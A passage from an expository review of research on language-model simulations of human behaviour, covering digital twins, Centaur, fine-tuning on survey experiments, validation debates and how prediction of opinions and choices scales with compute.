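All those answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, but they improved the correlation. For example, two people of similar background might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins with full information might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the twins with full information put the two people in the right order.

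A correlation of 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and several other set-ups, but never got above 0.232. The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation, so they were roughly as informative about the average as a survey of ten people.

Part of the problem was that the twins' answers were, on average, closer to those the model gave with no information about anyone than to those of the people they represented. The twins also tended to give the correct answer when people did not know it. In one study, they showed no default effect (the tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a new experiment, but a strong one in a classic version that was probably in the model's training text.

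These results look much worse than Park and colleagues', partly because the two teams calculate correlation differently. Park and colleagues correlate each person's answers with the agent's across questions. An agent can do well on that measure by giving common answers, even if it can't tell one person from another. But in the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues also repeated Peng and colleagues' comparison with an uninformed model. Agents with demographic facts agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time and with the uninformed model 75 per cent. Agents with interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the uninformed model 64 per cent. Rich data can therefore make agents more like the people they simulate than like the uninformed model.

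The agents in that test had an easier task, though. They answered attitude questions with the person's other attitudes in the prompt, which Park and colleagues describe as "predicting like" from like. Peng and colleagues' twins had to answer questions from new studies on a wide range of subjects.

Studies of existing household panels also suggest that the type of question matters. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel. Going from basic demographics to the fullest profiles raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on questions that a model without personal information got wrong, but by only 2.2 points on easy ones. The best twins reached an accuracy of 0.788, although the survey was not designed for building them. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave agents the earlier answers of members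 of a Dutch panel and tested them on later ones. The earlier answers brought the spread of the agents' responses closer to the human one, especially on stable attitudes and values, but the agents still had limited ability to predict individuals. They did worst with rare answers and subjective questions. This weakens the case for personal data, because a simulated generic person is least useful in those same cases.

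### Training on what people chose

Fine-tuning can teach a model from many people's recorded behaviour at once. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025 as a general model of human cognition. Its training set, Psych-101, contains over 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). Binz and colleagues described each experiment in ordinary language, including the instructions, the participant's choices and their outcomes. They then trained a version of Llama, Meta's open model, to predict only the choices, not the rest of the text.

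Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its fine-tuning data better than the original Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also outperformed models that psychologists had designed for the task. It still outperformed the original Llama in experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

Some psychologists doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Ziems and colleagues, citing work by Bowers and others, say that language models often violate the constraints on human thinking. For example, people can keep only a handful of digits in mind, whereas a language model has its whole prompt available at every step. Accurate predictions may be enough for simulation, whatever process produces them. But a model that predicts choices correctly through the wrong process is more likely to fail in the situations people most want to simulate, which are unlike its training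 experiments.

Psych-101 also has little to do with life in a village. By Ziems and colleagues' count, 44 per cent of its experiments are mostly tasks in which people try to maximise a reward, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Another 23 per cent concern decision-making and mental shortcuts, and 10 per cent learning associations. The data set also doesn't record participants' demographics, so a model can learn from it how people tend to choose, but not how a 52-year-old goat-keeper differs from a student.

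Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the model behind their digital twins, combining its general training on behaviour with detailed data about each person. It did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model on which Centaur is built, the format of their prompts or the unfamiliar questions may explain this, so the result is weak evidence against the approach.

Kolluri and colleagues used data closer to social life. They collected 210 experiments from a programme that runs studies on representative samples of Americans. The experiments contain 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people. Each training example gives a participant's demographic profile, what the participant read or saw, and the question. The model has to predict the participant's answer. The team fine-tuned two small post-trained models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the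 other 40.

The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale, here from 0 to 1, to turn one distribution into the other. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's distance was 0.205, no better than the 0.203 for answers spread evenly over the scale. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.151, while GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.174 with an ordinary prompt. Random resamples of the human answers differed from the full set by 0.125, so the fine-tuned model was fairly close to the best score anyone could expect.

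But Qwen's accuracy for individuals fell from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. The village example shows why. If six households in ten would cut back and nothing in their profiles reveals which, a model that always predicts cutting back is right 60 per cent of the time, while one that predicts it for a random six in ten reproduces the split but is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. Kolluri and colleagues also tried a method that rewards the model for preferring a person's actual answer to a different answer from someone else. That raised Qwen's individual accuracy to 74.0 per cent, but its distance of 0.181 was worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers who fine-tune a model may therefore have to choose between accuracy for individuals and accuracy for the population.

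Fine-tuning helped most when the model had already seen part of the experiment it was predicting. The figures below are Wasserstein distances for Llama, with the best fine-tuned version in each case:

| What the training data left out | Before | After | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experimental conditions | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Some questions | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| The whole experiment | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

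Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models can already predict how a change in conditions affects people, but get the baseline answers wrong. The top row may have a less favourable explanation. Different conditions in an experiment often produce similar answers, so a model could score well by repeating the spread of answers it saw in training, without learning what the new condition does. The bottom row is more relevant to a village that wants to know the effect of a fine nobody has tried, and the improvement there was much smaller. Prompting the original models to reason before answering achieved about 70 per cent of that improvement without fine-tuning.

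All the participants in this data set were Americans answering closed questions. These tests do not measure whether such training also makes agents respond more realistically to one another.

### Park's case for a different kind of model

Park, who led both the Smallville study and the interview study, now argues that prompting has limits. In an August 2026 podcast, Latent Space's *Simulation*, he said that prompting is enough when a model already has the right "social physics" and only needs to react to a situation. He thinks developers must change the weights when the model has to learn new social physics. He doesn't believe current models have learned enough of it, because web text mostly records what people say about themselves and much less of what they do.

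Park also objects to developers' aim of building models that are rational and excel at problems with correct answers, because a simulation has to reproduce people's mistakes and odd preferences. He used to walk 40 minutes home from Stanford because it helped him think, but a model would probably have called him a taxi. In a June 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he said that progress in simulating people has more or less plateaued under the current approach, and that a better model would have to represent the diversity of human values and tastes.

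Park wants to train such a model on interviews, on records such as purchases, and above all on randomised experiments. Purchase records might show that people who saw a discount bought more, but those people may have been looking for a bargain anyway. If a researcher offers the discount to a random half of shoppers, any systematic difference between the halves is due to the discount. Park also wants participants' choices to have real stakes, for instance in an online shop that delivers what they buy.

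Park has a commercial interest in this approach because he runs Simile, which he founded with Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, two co-authors of the interview study. Companies tell Simile which population they want to understand, and it recruits and questions real people, then sells access to agents based on those people. Its customers, which include the pharmacy chain CVS, use the agents to test products and advertising messages and to rehearse earnings calls. According to 20VC's *Simile CEO* (2026), the company recently raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Park and colleagues state that they designed the interview study and collected its data before the company existed, and that the interviews will not be used commercially.

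In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Park said that Simile considers a simulation good enough to base decisions on if its total variation distance is below 0.15. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real shares for each answer. If 70 per cent of villagers would report a neighbour and the simulated share is 90 per cent, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, which is too high. Park told Latent Space that general-purpose models are sometimes only 20 to 30 per cent accurate for narrow groups of customers, and that clients get excited when accuracy reaches 85 per cent, but he did not describe the tests behind these figures.

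The published evidence supports part of his argument. Ziems and colleagues found that larger models do better on most of the simulation tasks they tested, which counts against a general plateau, but human biases such as risk aversion are an exception. The results of the economic games in the interview study fit his distinction between what people say and what they do, since more self-description did not make the agents' choices more realistic.

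Changing the weights has not yet solved that problem either. In their latest version, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on participants' responses, including interviews and survey answers. Its average error on the games was 0.24, lower than any prompted agent's, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It was also too generous, whereas the prompted agents focused too much on earnings. Five games and about a thousand people are a small training set for this purpose. Park says that Simile's models improve predictably with more human data and computation, but he has not given figures for that in either interview.

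## The case that human-like output is weak evidence about people

Sceptics accept that language models can write a convincing quarrel between neighbours or a plausible reason for drawing less water. They doubt that this reveals much about what real neighbours would do, especially once someone changes the village's rules. More detailed personas and more training on human data make the output more human-like, but that alone doesn't remove the doubt.

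### An old problem made worse

Social scientists distrusted agent-based models long before language models. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, recount two complaints: the agents were too simple to stand for people, and modellers often based their rules on intuition, with little data to check them against. A model with many adjustable parts can reproduce almost any pattern, so reproducing one is weak evidence that the model is right. Researchers who tried to replicate published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs.

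Language models seem to address the first complaint, since their agents can remember, argue and tell stories. Larooij and Törnberg think language models make the second one worse. A researcher can read Schelling's rule and change the threshold from a half to a third, but can't work out from billions of weights why a simulated family moved house. The model may also stereotype some groups and behave erratically in situations unlike those in its training text. Because that text includes social science, a model whose simulated users sort themselves into echo chambers may be reproducing a finding from that text. A match with a well-known pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

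### How researchers checked 35 simulations

To see how researchers deal with this, Larooij and Törnberg searched a database of scientific papers in March 2025. They kept 35 studies, including Smallville, in which several language-model agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. The interview study did not qualify because its agents never interact. Larooij and Törnberg also left out Argyle and colleagues' simulated voters, which they class as synthetic data.

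| What researchers compared the simulation with | Main check | Supporting check |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns, without a numerical benchmark | 14 | 6 |
| The judgement of people or of language models | 12 | 2 |
| Data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Earlier models | 2 | 5 |
| Itself, for consistency | 1 | 3 |

Larooij and Törnberg classify 22 of the 35 studies as relying mainly on subjective checks, though some studies had more than one main check. They classify 15 as relying on subjective checks alone. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model whether its own output was plausible.

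Larooij and Törnberg set three requirements for adequate validation. The check must concern the mechanism or outcome that the simulation is supposed to explain. It must use data from people or preregistered experimental benchmarks. The result must hold over several runs and, where possible, under changes to the main settings. A study of how a ranking algorithm spreads rumours would fail the first requirement if it showed only that the simulated posts read like real ones. It would need to show that agents share posts, react to what they see and form ties as users do.

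By this standard, even the studies that used human data rarely succeeded. However, Larooij and Törnberg don't report how many met all three requirements, and one person did all the classifying, so their counts of methods are better supported than their overall verdict. They also see progress, since about half the studies made some objective comparison, whereas older agent-based models often relied on informal arguments that the results were plausible.

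Most of the studies reported a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing general conclusions from one case study. They attribute this partly to cost. In their example, 100 agents have ten short interactions in each of 100 rounds, which takes 100,000 model calls. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1. They give the second figure as half a million, which doesn't follow from their prices. Agents with long memories cost far more per call. But ten repeats of the example with the cheapest model would have cost $50, so cost does not justify every single-run study.

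Researchers have since developed stricter tests. For example, *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated users' comments with what the real users wrote. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), published in October, still describes validation methods for such simulations as "nascent".

### Sounding right and deciding right

Li and Tao trace the problem to two mismatches between what researchers build and what they want to learn. The first is between playing a role plausibly and deciding as a person in that role would. Researchers tune agents to produce coherent text that stays in character, and often judge them by their transcripts. But a simulation needs agents whose decisions respond to incentives, limited information and social pressure as people's decisions do.

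A persona such as "52, keeps eleven goats, sits on the water committee" is compatible with many decision rules, and the model fills the gap with whatever its training suggests, which may be a stereotype. Fine-tuning on people's accounts of themselves may not help, because a model can get better at describing motives without acting on them when incentives change. The interview study is consistent with this, since its transcripts helped agents predict survey answers but not choices in the money games. Training on recorded choices, as with Centaur, avoids this objection, but Li and Tao would still ask whether the model handles incentives unlike those in its training data.

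Their other mismatch arises when researchers treat society as a conversation. Much of what people do depends on what they happen to see, what they can afford and what gets punished. Suppose five villagers, Ines, Tomas, Rosa, Luis and Marta, share a social feed with three posts:

| Post | Likes | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas: the committee is hiding the real water level | 3 | Oldest |
| Rosa: I measured 2.5 metres this morning | 1 | Middle |
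| Luis: goat for sale | 0 | Newest |

Each screen has room for two posts. If the platform ranks posts by likes, Ines sees Tomas's rumour and Rosa's measurement. If it shows the newest posts first, she sees the goat post and the measurement, so she can't pass on the rumour.

Suppose the simulation consists only of messages, and every agent receives all of them in the order they were written. Ines's prompt is then the same under both ranking rules, so the model computes the same probabilities, and the simulated effect of the new algorithm is exactly zero, whatever the real effect would be. The researcher could add a sentence to the prompt announcing the change, but that would test how people react to news about an algorithm, and most users see their screens change without getting such news. Simulating a higher tax audit rate raises the same difficulty, because the higher rate works partly by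 catching and fining more people, and a simulation without tax returns or fines can only announce it.

### Thirteen parts of a simulator

Li and Tao respond by formally defining a simulator as a version of a Markov game. In such a game, several players act in rounds, and the probabilities for the next state of the world depend only on the present state and the players' actions. The table applies their definition to the villagers' feed. The subscript *i* marks parts that each agent has separately.

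| Symbol | Meaning | In the feed | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | Environment | Posts, likes and platform rules | Researcher |
| *G* | Network | Who follows whom | Researcher |
| *C* | Outside conditions | The drought; a new fine | Researcher |
| *M*ᵢ | Mental state | Ines's memories and her distrust of Tomas | Researcher, with gaps filled by the model |
| *O*ᵢ | Observations | The two posts on her screen | Researcher |
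| *A*ᵢ | Possible actions | Post, like, follow, do nothing | Researcher |
| *P*ᵢ | Policy | The probability that she takes each action | Language model |
| *U*ᵢ | Mental update | What she remembers afterwards | Researcher's program, sometimes with summaries by the model |
| *R*ᵢ | Reward | Likes gained; suspension for false posts | Researcher |
| *D*₀ | Starting distribution | Who the five are, whom they follow and what they know at first | Researcher |
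| Sch | Scheduler | Which villagers act this round | Researcher |
| Vis | Visibility | The ranking algorithm | Researcher |
| Tr | Transition | Adding posts, counting likes, updating follows | Researcher |

With lower-case letters for the values in the present round, primes for those in the next, and ~ for a random draw, one round goes as follows:

1. (*o*, *v*) ~ Vis(· | *e*, *g*, *c*). The ranking algorithm fills all five screens, and *v* records who saw what.
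2. *I* = Sch(*e*, *g*, *c*). The scheduler picks the set *I* of villagers who act, say Ines and Marta.
3. *a*ᵢ ~ *P*ᵢ(· | *o*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ; *ℓ*ᵢ). The model chooses an action for each of them. The term *ℓ*ᵢ covers the choice of model, the prompt template and any tools.
4. *m*ᵢ′ = *U*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *v*, *e*, *g*, *c*). The program updates their memories.
5. (*e*′, *g*′) ~ Tr(· | *e*, *g*, *c*, *a*). The program updates the feed and the network.

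To test the new ranking rule, the researcher changes Vis and leaves everything else alone.

Pretraining contributes mainly to *P*ᵢ, which post-training and the researcher's prompt also affect. A model that had learned perfectly how people choose would still lack information about who follows whom in this village or who checks the feed at breakfast. It is also easy to overlook that none of the five steps in the definition uses the reward *R*ᵢ, so a suspension for spreading rumours affects Tomas only if the researcher also builds it into what he sees, remembers or can do.

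Li and Tao recommend changing one part at a time, repeating each comparison with different random seeds and reworded prompts, and reporting the whole spread of results. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't make a simulation valid, and they ran no experiments with it. Not every simulator has the fault they describe. OASIS, a simulated social-media platform they discuss, already has a recommendation system and a clock that controls when agents act.

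Some modellers worry that specifying the environment explicitly brings back the rigid rules that language models were supposed to replace. Li and Tao answer that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and software defaults, where they are harder to inspect. For example, if a researcher mentions a new fine in every villager's prompt, the simulation assumes that everyone has heard about it.

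Taillandier and colleagues, who build agent-based models, propose dividing the work. A conventional model would keep track of physical limits and resources, and a small language model or simple rules would handle routine behaviour. A large model would suggest actions in unusual situations, and a filter based on psychological theory would reject implausible ones. This design would supply the missing environment. They also think it would make decisions transparent, but the filter can show only that a suggestion passed, not why the model made it.

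### The reply

The best-known defence came before Li and Tao's paper and answers earlier critics. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, describe five challenges that they consider tractable:

- **Diversity:** simulated people are too alike. In one game, players ask for 11 to 20 points and get 20 extra if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.
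- **Bias:** the model is systematically wrong about particular groups. Removing stereotypes can make this worse. A model that made half of all chief executives women would misrepresent the Fortune 500, where about 90 per cent are men.
- **Sycophancy:** the model tries too hard to please. GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do, and became more trusting when told to.
- **Alienness:** the model gets human-like results by a process unlike a human one. On personality tests, models reproduced the broad patterns but went wrong on individual questions.
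- **Generalisation:** accuracy falls outside familiar cases. Models did poorly at predicting what people would pay for toothpaste in flavours that nobody sells.

Anthis and colleagues suggest remedies for the first three, such as including interviews in the prompt, fine-tuning, and asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing the person. They concede that these may not solve the last two, and for those they recommend better theories of how models work and repeated testing as AI improves.

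Their most impressive evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Predicted and actual average effects correlated at 0.85, or 0.91 after adjustment for sampling error. Anthis and colleagues describe the second figure as 91 per cent of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 accounts for 83 per cent (0.91²). The adjusted correlation was 0.94 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the training text, so the model was not just repeating published findings. But the participants answered the surveys by themselves, and the predictions were much less accurate for field experiments.

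### Pilot studies

Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for exploratory work that generates ideas and for pilot studies, which look for flaws in a planned experiment and estimate the size of its effect. Mistakes do less harm in these uses because a study of real people follows. They consider it more ambitious to replicate human studies or to check how far results depend on the method. Complete studies without human subjects, including tests of large-scale policies, would have to wait for progress on the five challenges.

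Even a pilot study has to separate good ideas from bad ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, it would be useless as a filter:

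Suppose 20 of 100 ideas would work on people. The simulation approves 0.81 × 20 ≈ 16 of these and 0.83 × 80 ≈ 66 of the other 80. About 16 of the 82 approved ideas would therefore work, or about one in five, the same share as before the simulation.

The two figures are the highest across several models, so this is close to a worst case. Researchers could also rank ideas by predicted effect size, which Hewitt and colleagues' results would support, or use the pilot only to find confusing instructions. They should be wary of using the pilot to decide how many people to recruit, given the fivefold exaggeration in the interview study.

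For firm conclusions, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses human data to correct the simulation. In a simple version, suppose 1,000 simulated households cut their water use by 40 per cent on average. The researcher then studies 50 real households, chosen at random from the same population. These households cut back by 30 per cent and their simulated counterparts by 42, so the researcher subtracts the 12-point difference from the original 40 and estimates 28 per cent. The human data remove the bias, and the simulation makes the estimate more precise if it predicts well which households cut back more. But researchers cannot calibrate a simulation this way for a policy that no real household has experienced.

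### What the two sides dispute

The two sides largely agree about what these simulations can be used for now. Larooij and Törnberg see them as useful for early theorising and trying out ideas quickly. Taillandier and colleagues accept them for exploration and educational games, but not for forecasting or confirming hypotheses.

Li and Tao overstate their disagreement with Anthis and colleagues by attributing to them the view that sufficiently human-like individuals would produce realistic societies. Anthis and colleagues focus on people in isolation because they expect more complex simulations to depend on getting individual responses right. This makes accurate individuals necessary but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

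The main dispute is whether the remaining faults are engineering problems. Too little diversity looks like one, because researchers can measure it against human data and see whether a change helps. Alienness and generalisation are harder because they matter most in situations where no human data exist. Larooij and Törnberg regard validation as a fundamental unsolved problem. They doubt that current simulations can contribute theory or findings, because the simulations are too opaque to isolate a mechanism, as Schelling's checkerboard model does, and too poorly tested to count as data. Anthis and colleagues expect models to become more human-like as they improve, and want researchers to register predictions before collecting human data. A long record of correct predictions about new situations would weaken the sceptics' case, even if nobody could explain how the model made them.

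How much evidence a simulation needs depends on the claim, and Ye and colleagues distinguish three levels. A researcher who uses the village only to suggest that rumours might empty a well must show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. To claim that rumours cause the well to empty, the researcher must also vary the agents' memories, their contacts and the environment. Realistic totals aren't enough, because the same overall pattern can arise in different ways from run to run, and just reformatting a persona can change how often agents cooperate. Advising a real village to ban rumours or introduce a fine requires the strictest checks, because the villagers may take the simulated effect for a forecast.

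## What pretraining teaches about people, and whether larger models know more

If making models larger is enough to make them better at simulating people, some of the faults that sceptics point to will shrink without any work by social scientists. Ziems and colleagues tested this by measuring how well models of very different sizes predict people's answers and choices. They also checked whether models that do well on ordinary AI benchmarks are good at these predictions.

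They used base models because the narrowing effect of post-training would have obscured the effect of pretraining. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) also uses base models, citing Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models of different sizes and families less like people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that post-training also erases differences between cultures.

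### Opinions, choices and later answers

The opinion task comes from the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions about their values. Ziems and colleagues used answers from 17 countries and regions and grouped respondents by region, sex, age, education, class, how important religion is to them, and whether they live in a town or the countryside. One sample prompt describes a working-class woman in rural Bangladesh, born between 1981 and 1996, who has a primary education and considers religion very important. It then lists four possible answers to the question of how important family is in her life.

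The team used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the probability the model assigned to each answer with the share of the real group who chose it. They kept only questions with at least 30 responses from the group, so the test provides little evidence about very small groups.

The behaviour task uses Psych-101, the collection of experiments that Binz and colleagues used to train Centaur. The model reads a participant's choices and winnings so far and predicts the next choice.

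The forecasting task uses Americans' Changing Lives, a study that questioned the same people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. In one sample prompt, a person talked on the phone with friends, neighbours or relatives two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011, and the model has to predict the answer for 2019. To choose the background facts for each question, the team had GPT-4.1-mini go through 379 papers that used the study.

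On these last two tasks, a model's error is its loss on what the person did, calculated with the same −ln *q* penalty as in pretraining. Only the opinion task tests the social prior in the strict sense, because the other prompts contain the person's own past behaviour and a model can do fairly well by continuing the pattern.

### Eighty-five small models

To isolate the effect of computation, Ziems and colleagues took 85 models that share a design and a collection of web text called DCLM. The models have between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, or weights, and training each one took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed budget of operations can train a small model on a lot of text or a larger model on less. The team found the best combination for each budget and then fitted a line through these best cases:

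log(loss) = α + β × log(compute)

Under this power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^β, so the loss falls if β is negative. The line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in loss for behaviour (r² = 0.97), 88 per cent for forecasting and 85 per cent for opinions.

These figures measure how regularly models improve, and a model can improve very regularly while still performing poorly. The lines are also fitted to a handful of points, one for each budget, rather than to 85. Still, it is surprising that models learned more about both surveys and psychology experiments as training grew, since nobody chose the text or the training goal with either in mind.

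Oh and Gobet found the same tendency in models that developers had released for general use. Before any fine-tuning, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.731 on Psych-101, and the one with 14 billion had a loss of 0.647. This means the smaller model typically assigned a probability of about 48 per cent to the choice a person made, and the larger one about 52 per cent. A tenfold increase in size reduced the loss by 0.118 on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, compared with 0.062 on Psych-101.

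### Canada, Pakistan and the training text

The 85 models are too small for most practical uses, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. These differ in training text as well as size. The team combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, reasoning and programming into a single score for general ability.

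This score explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well the models predicted opinions in Canada, but only 8 per cent in Myanmar and about 6 per cent in Pakistan. Improving a model's general capability should therefore make it better at predicting Canadians' opinions, but there is little reason to expect the same for Pakistanis.

The likely reason is that web text contains much more about some places than others. In a sample of a billion tokens (words or parts of words) from DCLM, the team counted the names of ten large cities in each region. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Indian cities 12,601 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and cities in Myanmar 761 times. Pakistan has about six times as many people as Canada, but its cities appeared less than a seventh as often. Across regions, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.7 with how well general ability explained the models'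 performance.

City names are a rough measure, since a foreign news report about Karachi adds to the count without revealing much about how people there think about family. The published counts also cover only eight regions. Pakistani cities appeared almost five times as often as those in Myanmar, yet general ability explained slightly less for Pakistan.

For Canada, models that scored better on common-sense tests tended to have lower error. The correlation between error and score was −0.78 for working out what a pronoun refers to and −0.73 for working out how an everyday scene continues, compared with −0.38 for programming. This fits the idea that models learn about people from ordinary descriptions of what people do.

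Even the best open model predicted Myanmar poorly, with an average divergence of 0.48, compared with 0.23 for India. A divergence of 0.48 is about as bad as predicting a split of 97 to 3 when the real split is 70 to 30, and 0.23 is about as bad as predicting 93 to 7. Good predictions by every model therefore can't be the reason that general ability explains little of the variation for Myanmar.

### The forecast for Myanmar

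Ziems and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about Myanmar. Among the 85 controlled models, its divergence fell steadily as compute increased (r² = 0.9, slope = −0.25). They estimate that the divergence would approach zero with about 83 times the compute, since 0.48 / 0.25 = 1.92 and 10^1.92 ≈ 83.

This calculation assumes that the divergence falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute. But in the equation the team gives for its fits, the slope applies to the logarithm of the loss, and the same numbers then lead to a different answer:

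Straight line: 0.48 − 0.25 × log₁₀(83) = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
Power law: 0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.48 × 0.33 ≈ 0.16.

The appendix describes the Myanmar fit as "log-linear", but researchers use that term for both kinds of curve, so it doesn't show which one the slope belongs to. The straight line must fail before 100 times the compute, where it gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of −0.02, because this divergence can't be negative.

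A power law never reaches zero. A divergence of 0.16 would still be a big improvement, equivalent to predicting roughly 90 to 10 instead of 70 to 30. With an exponent of −0.25, reducing the divergence from 0.48 to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute, because (0.48 / 0.05)⁴ ≈ 8,500.

Both versions also take their starting point from the open models and their slope from the much smaller models in the controlled set. One of the open models, Yi 1.5 34B, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest training run in the controlled set.

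Ziems and colleagues advise caution about such extrapolations, though they cite a case in which Held predicted a language model's loss to within 0.2 per cent at 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Held was predicting loss, however, not opinions in one country. Results from the open models also give reason for doubt, because general ability explained only 8 per cent of the variation for Myanmar, less than it should have if larger training runs reliably improved predictions there. Developers may be raising benchmark scores with text about mathematics and code that contains nothing about Myanmar.

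### Predicting the next round of a survey

Forecasting improved slowly even for Americans, whom the training text covers well. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65 per cent of the answers correctly, with a loss of 0.9. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which would take more than 1,000 times the compute. If the model and its training text grew by the same factor, the text would have to grow about thirtyfold, to more than 100 trillion tokens.

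They also expect accuracy to stop rising at about 77 per cent if current trends continue. This is roughly where their straight line reaches zero loss: 65 + 5 × (0.9 / 0.36) = 77.5. But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 1, and so would be right every time. The relationship between loss and accuracy must change before loss reaches zero, so 77 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the limit.

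How accurately a model can predict people's behaviour ultimately depends on how predictable people are. For example, a woman may start phoning relatives more often because her husband has died, and her 2011 answers could not have revealed that.

It is also hard to tell how much of the 65 per cent comes from knowledge of people. Ziems and colleagues don't report how often repeating each person's previous answer would be right, and this rule might do well because many habits are stable. In their sample prompt, the model also receives the person's 2019 answer to a question about attending religious services, so part of the task is to fill a gap in a survey, which is easier than forecasting a whole new one.

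### Choosing among eight keys

The slot-machine tasks common in Psych-101 are known as bandits. In many of them, each option has its own fixed average payout, and predictions generally improved with compute. Ziems and colleagues suggest that large models, like people, can learn these payouts by a simple rule that moves the estimate for an option part of the way towards each new payout.

They estimate that for one such task, where the best model reached 72 per cent accuracy, about 40 times the compute would raise this to 90 per cent. That assumes people are consistent enough for 90 per cent to be possible. Oh and Gobet found that, after fine-tuning, models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had average losses of 0.51 to 0.54 on Psych-101, so performance may have reached a limit. One possible explanation is that the behaviour the models still fail to predict in these experiments is random.

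The structured bandit is harder to learn with the simple rule, because each option's reward gives information about the others. The version in the preprint *Centaur* (2024) has 534 participants and 30 rounds of ten choices among eight options. Within a round, rewards can rise or fall steadily along the row of options.

Suppose Ines plays a round in which key 1 pays 10 points and each key after it pays 4 more than the one before, so key 8 pays 38. She tries key 2 and gets 14, then tries key 5 and gets 26.

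If she learns about each key separately, starts with a guess of 25 for all of them and moves halfway towards each payout, her estimates are now:

Key 2 becomes 25 + ½ × (14 − 25) = 19.5, and key 5 becomes 25 + ½ × (26 − 25) = 25.5. Keys 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 are still 25.

She has no reason to prefer key 8 to key 1. But if she notices that the payout rose by 12 points over three keys, she will expect 38 from key 8 and may press it next. People use such patterns and find them faster with practice.

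The psychological model that the *Centaur* preprint uses for comparison captures this by giving each key a score:

score = estimated payout + weight × uncertainty

It estimates the payout of an untried key from the results of nearby keys, and the probability of choosing a key rises with its score. Key 8 scores higher than key 1 both on estimated payout, because it is closer to the key that paid well, and on how much Ines could learn, because it is further from any key she has tried. To predict her third choice, a language model must infer both the pattern and whether Ines is likely to have noticed it.

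### Which behaviours fail to improve

In the controlled set, more compute did nothing for predictions of the structured bandit. Ziems and colleagues suggest that people and models use different shortcuts to work out how the payouts are related. They single out four other tasks where scale seems to help little. The table gives r² for three relationships:

| What participants do | Compute and loss, controlled models | Loss and accuracy, open models | General ability and loss, open models |
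|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among options with related payouts | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Choose between risky gambles | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Explore options, in a study of patience | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Learn new tasks without forgetting old ones | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Learn related tasks that may need different strategies | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

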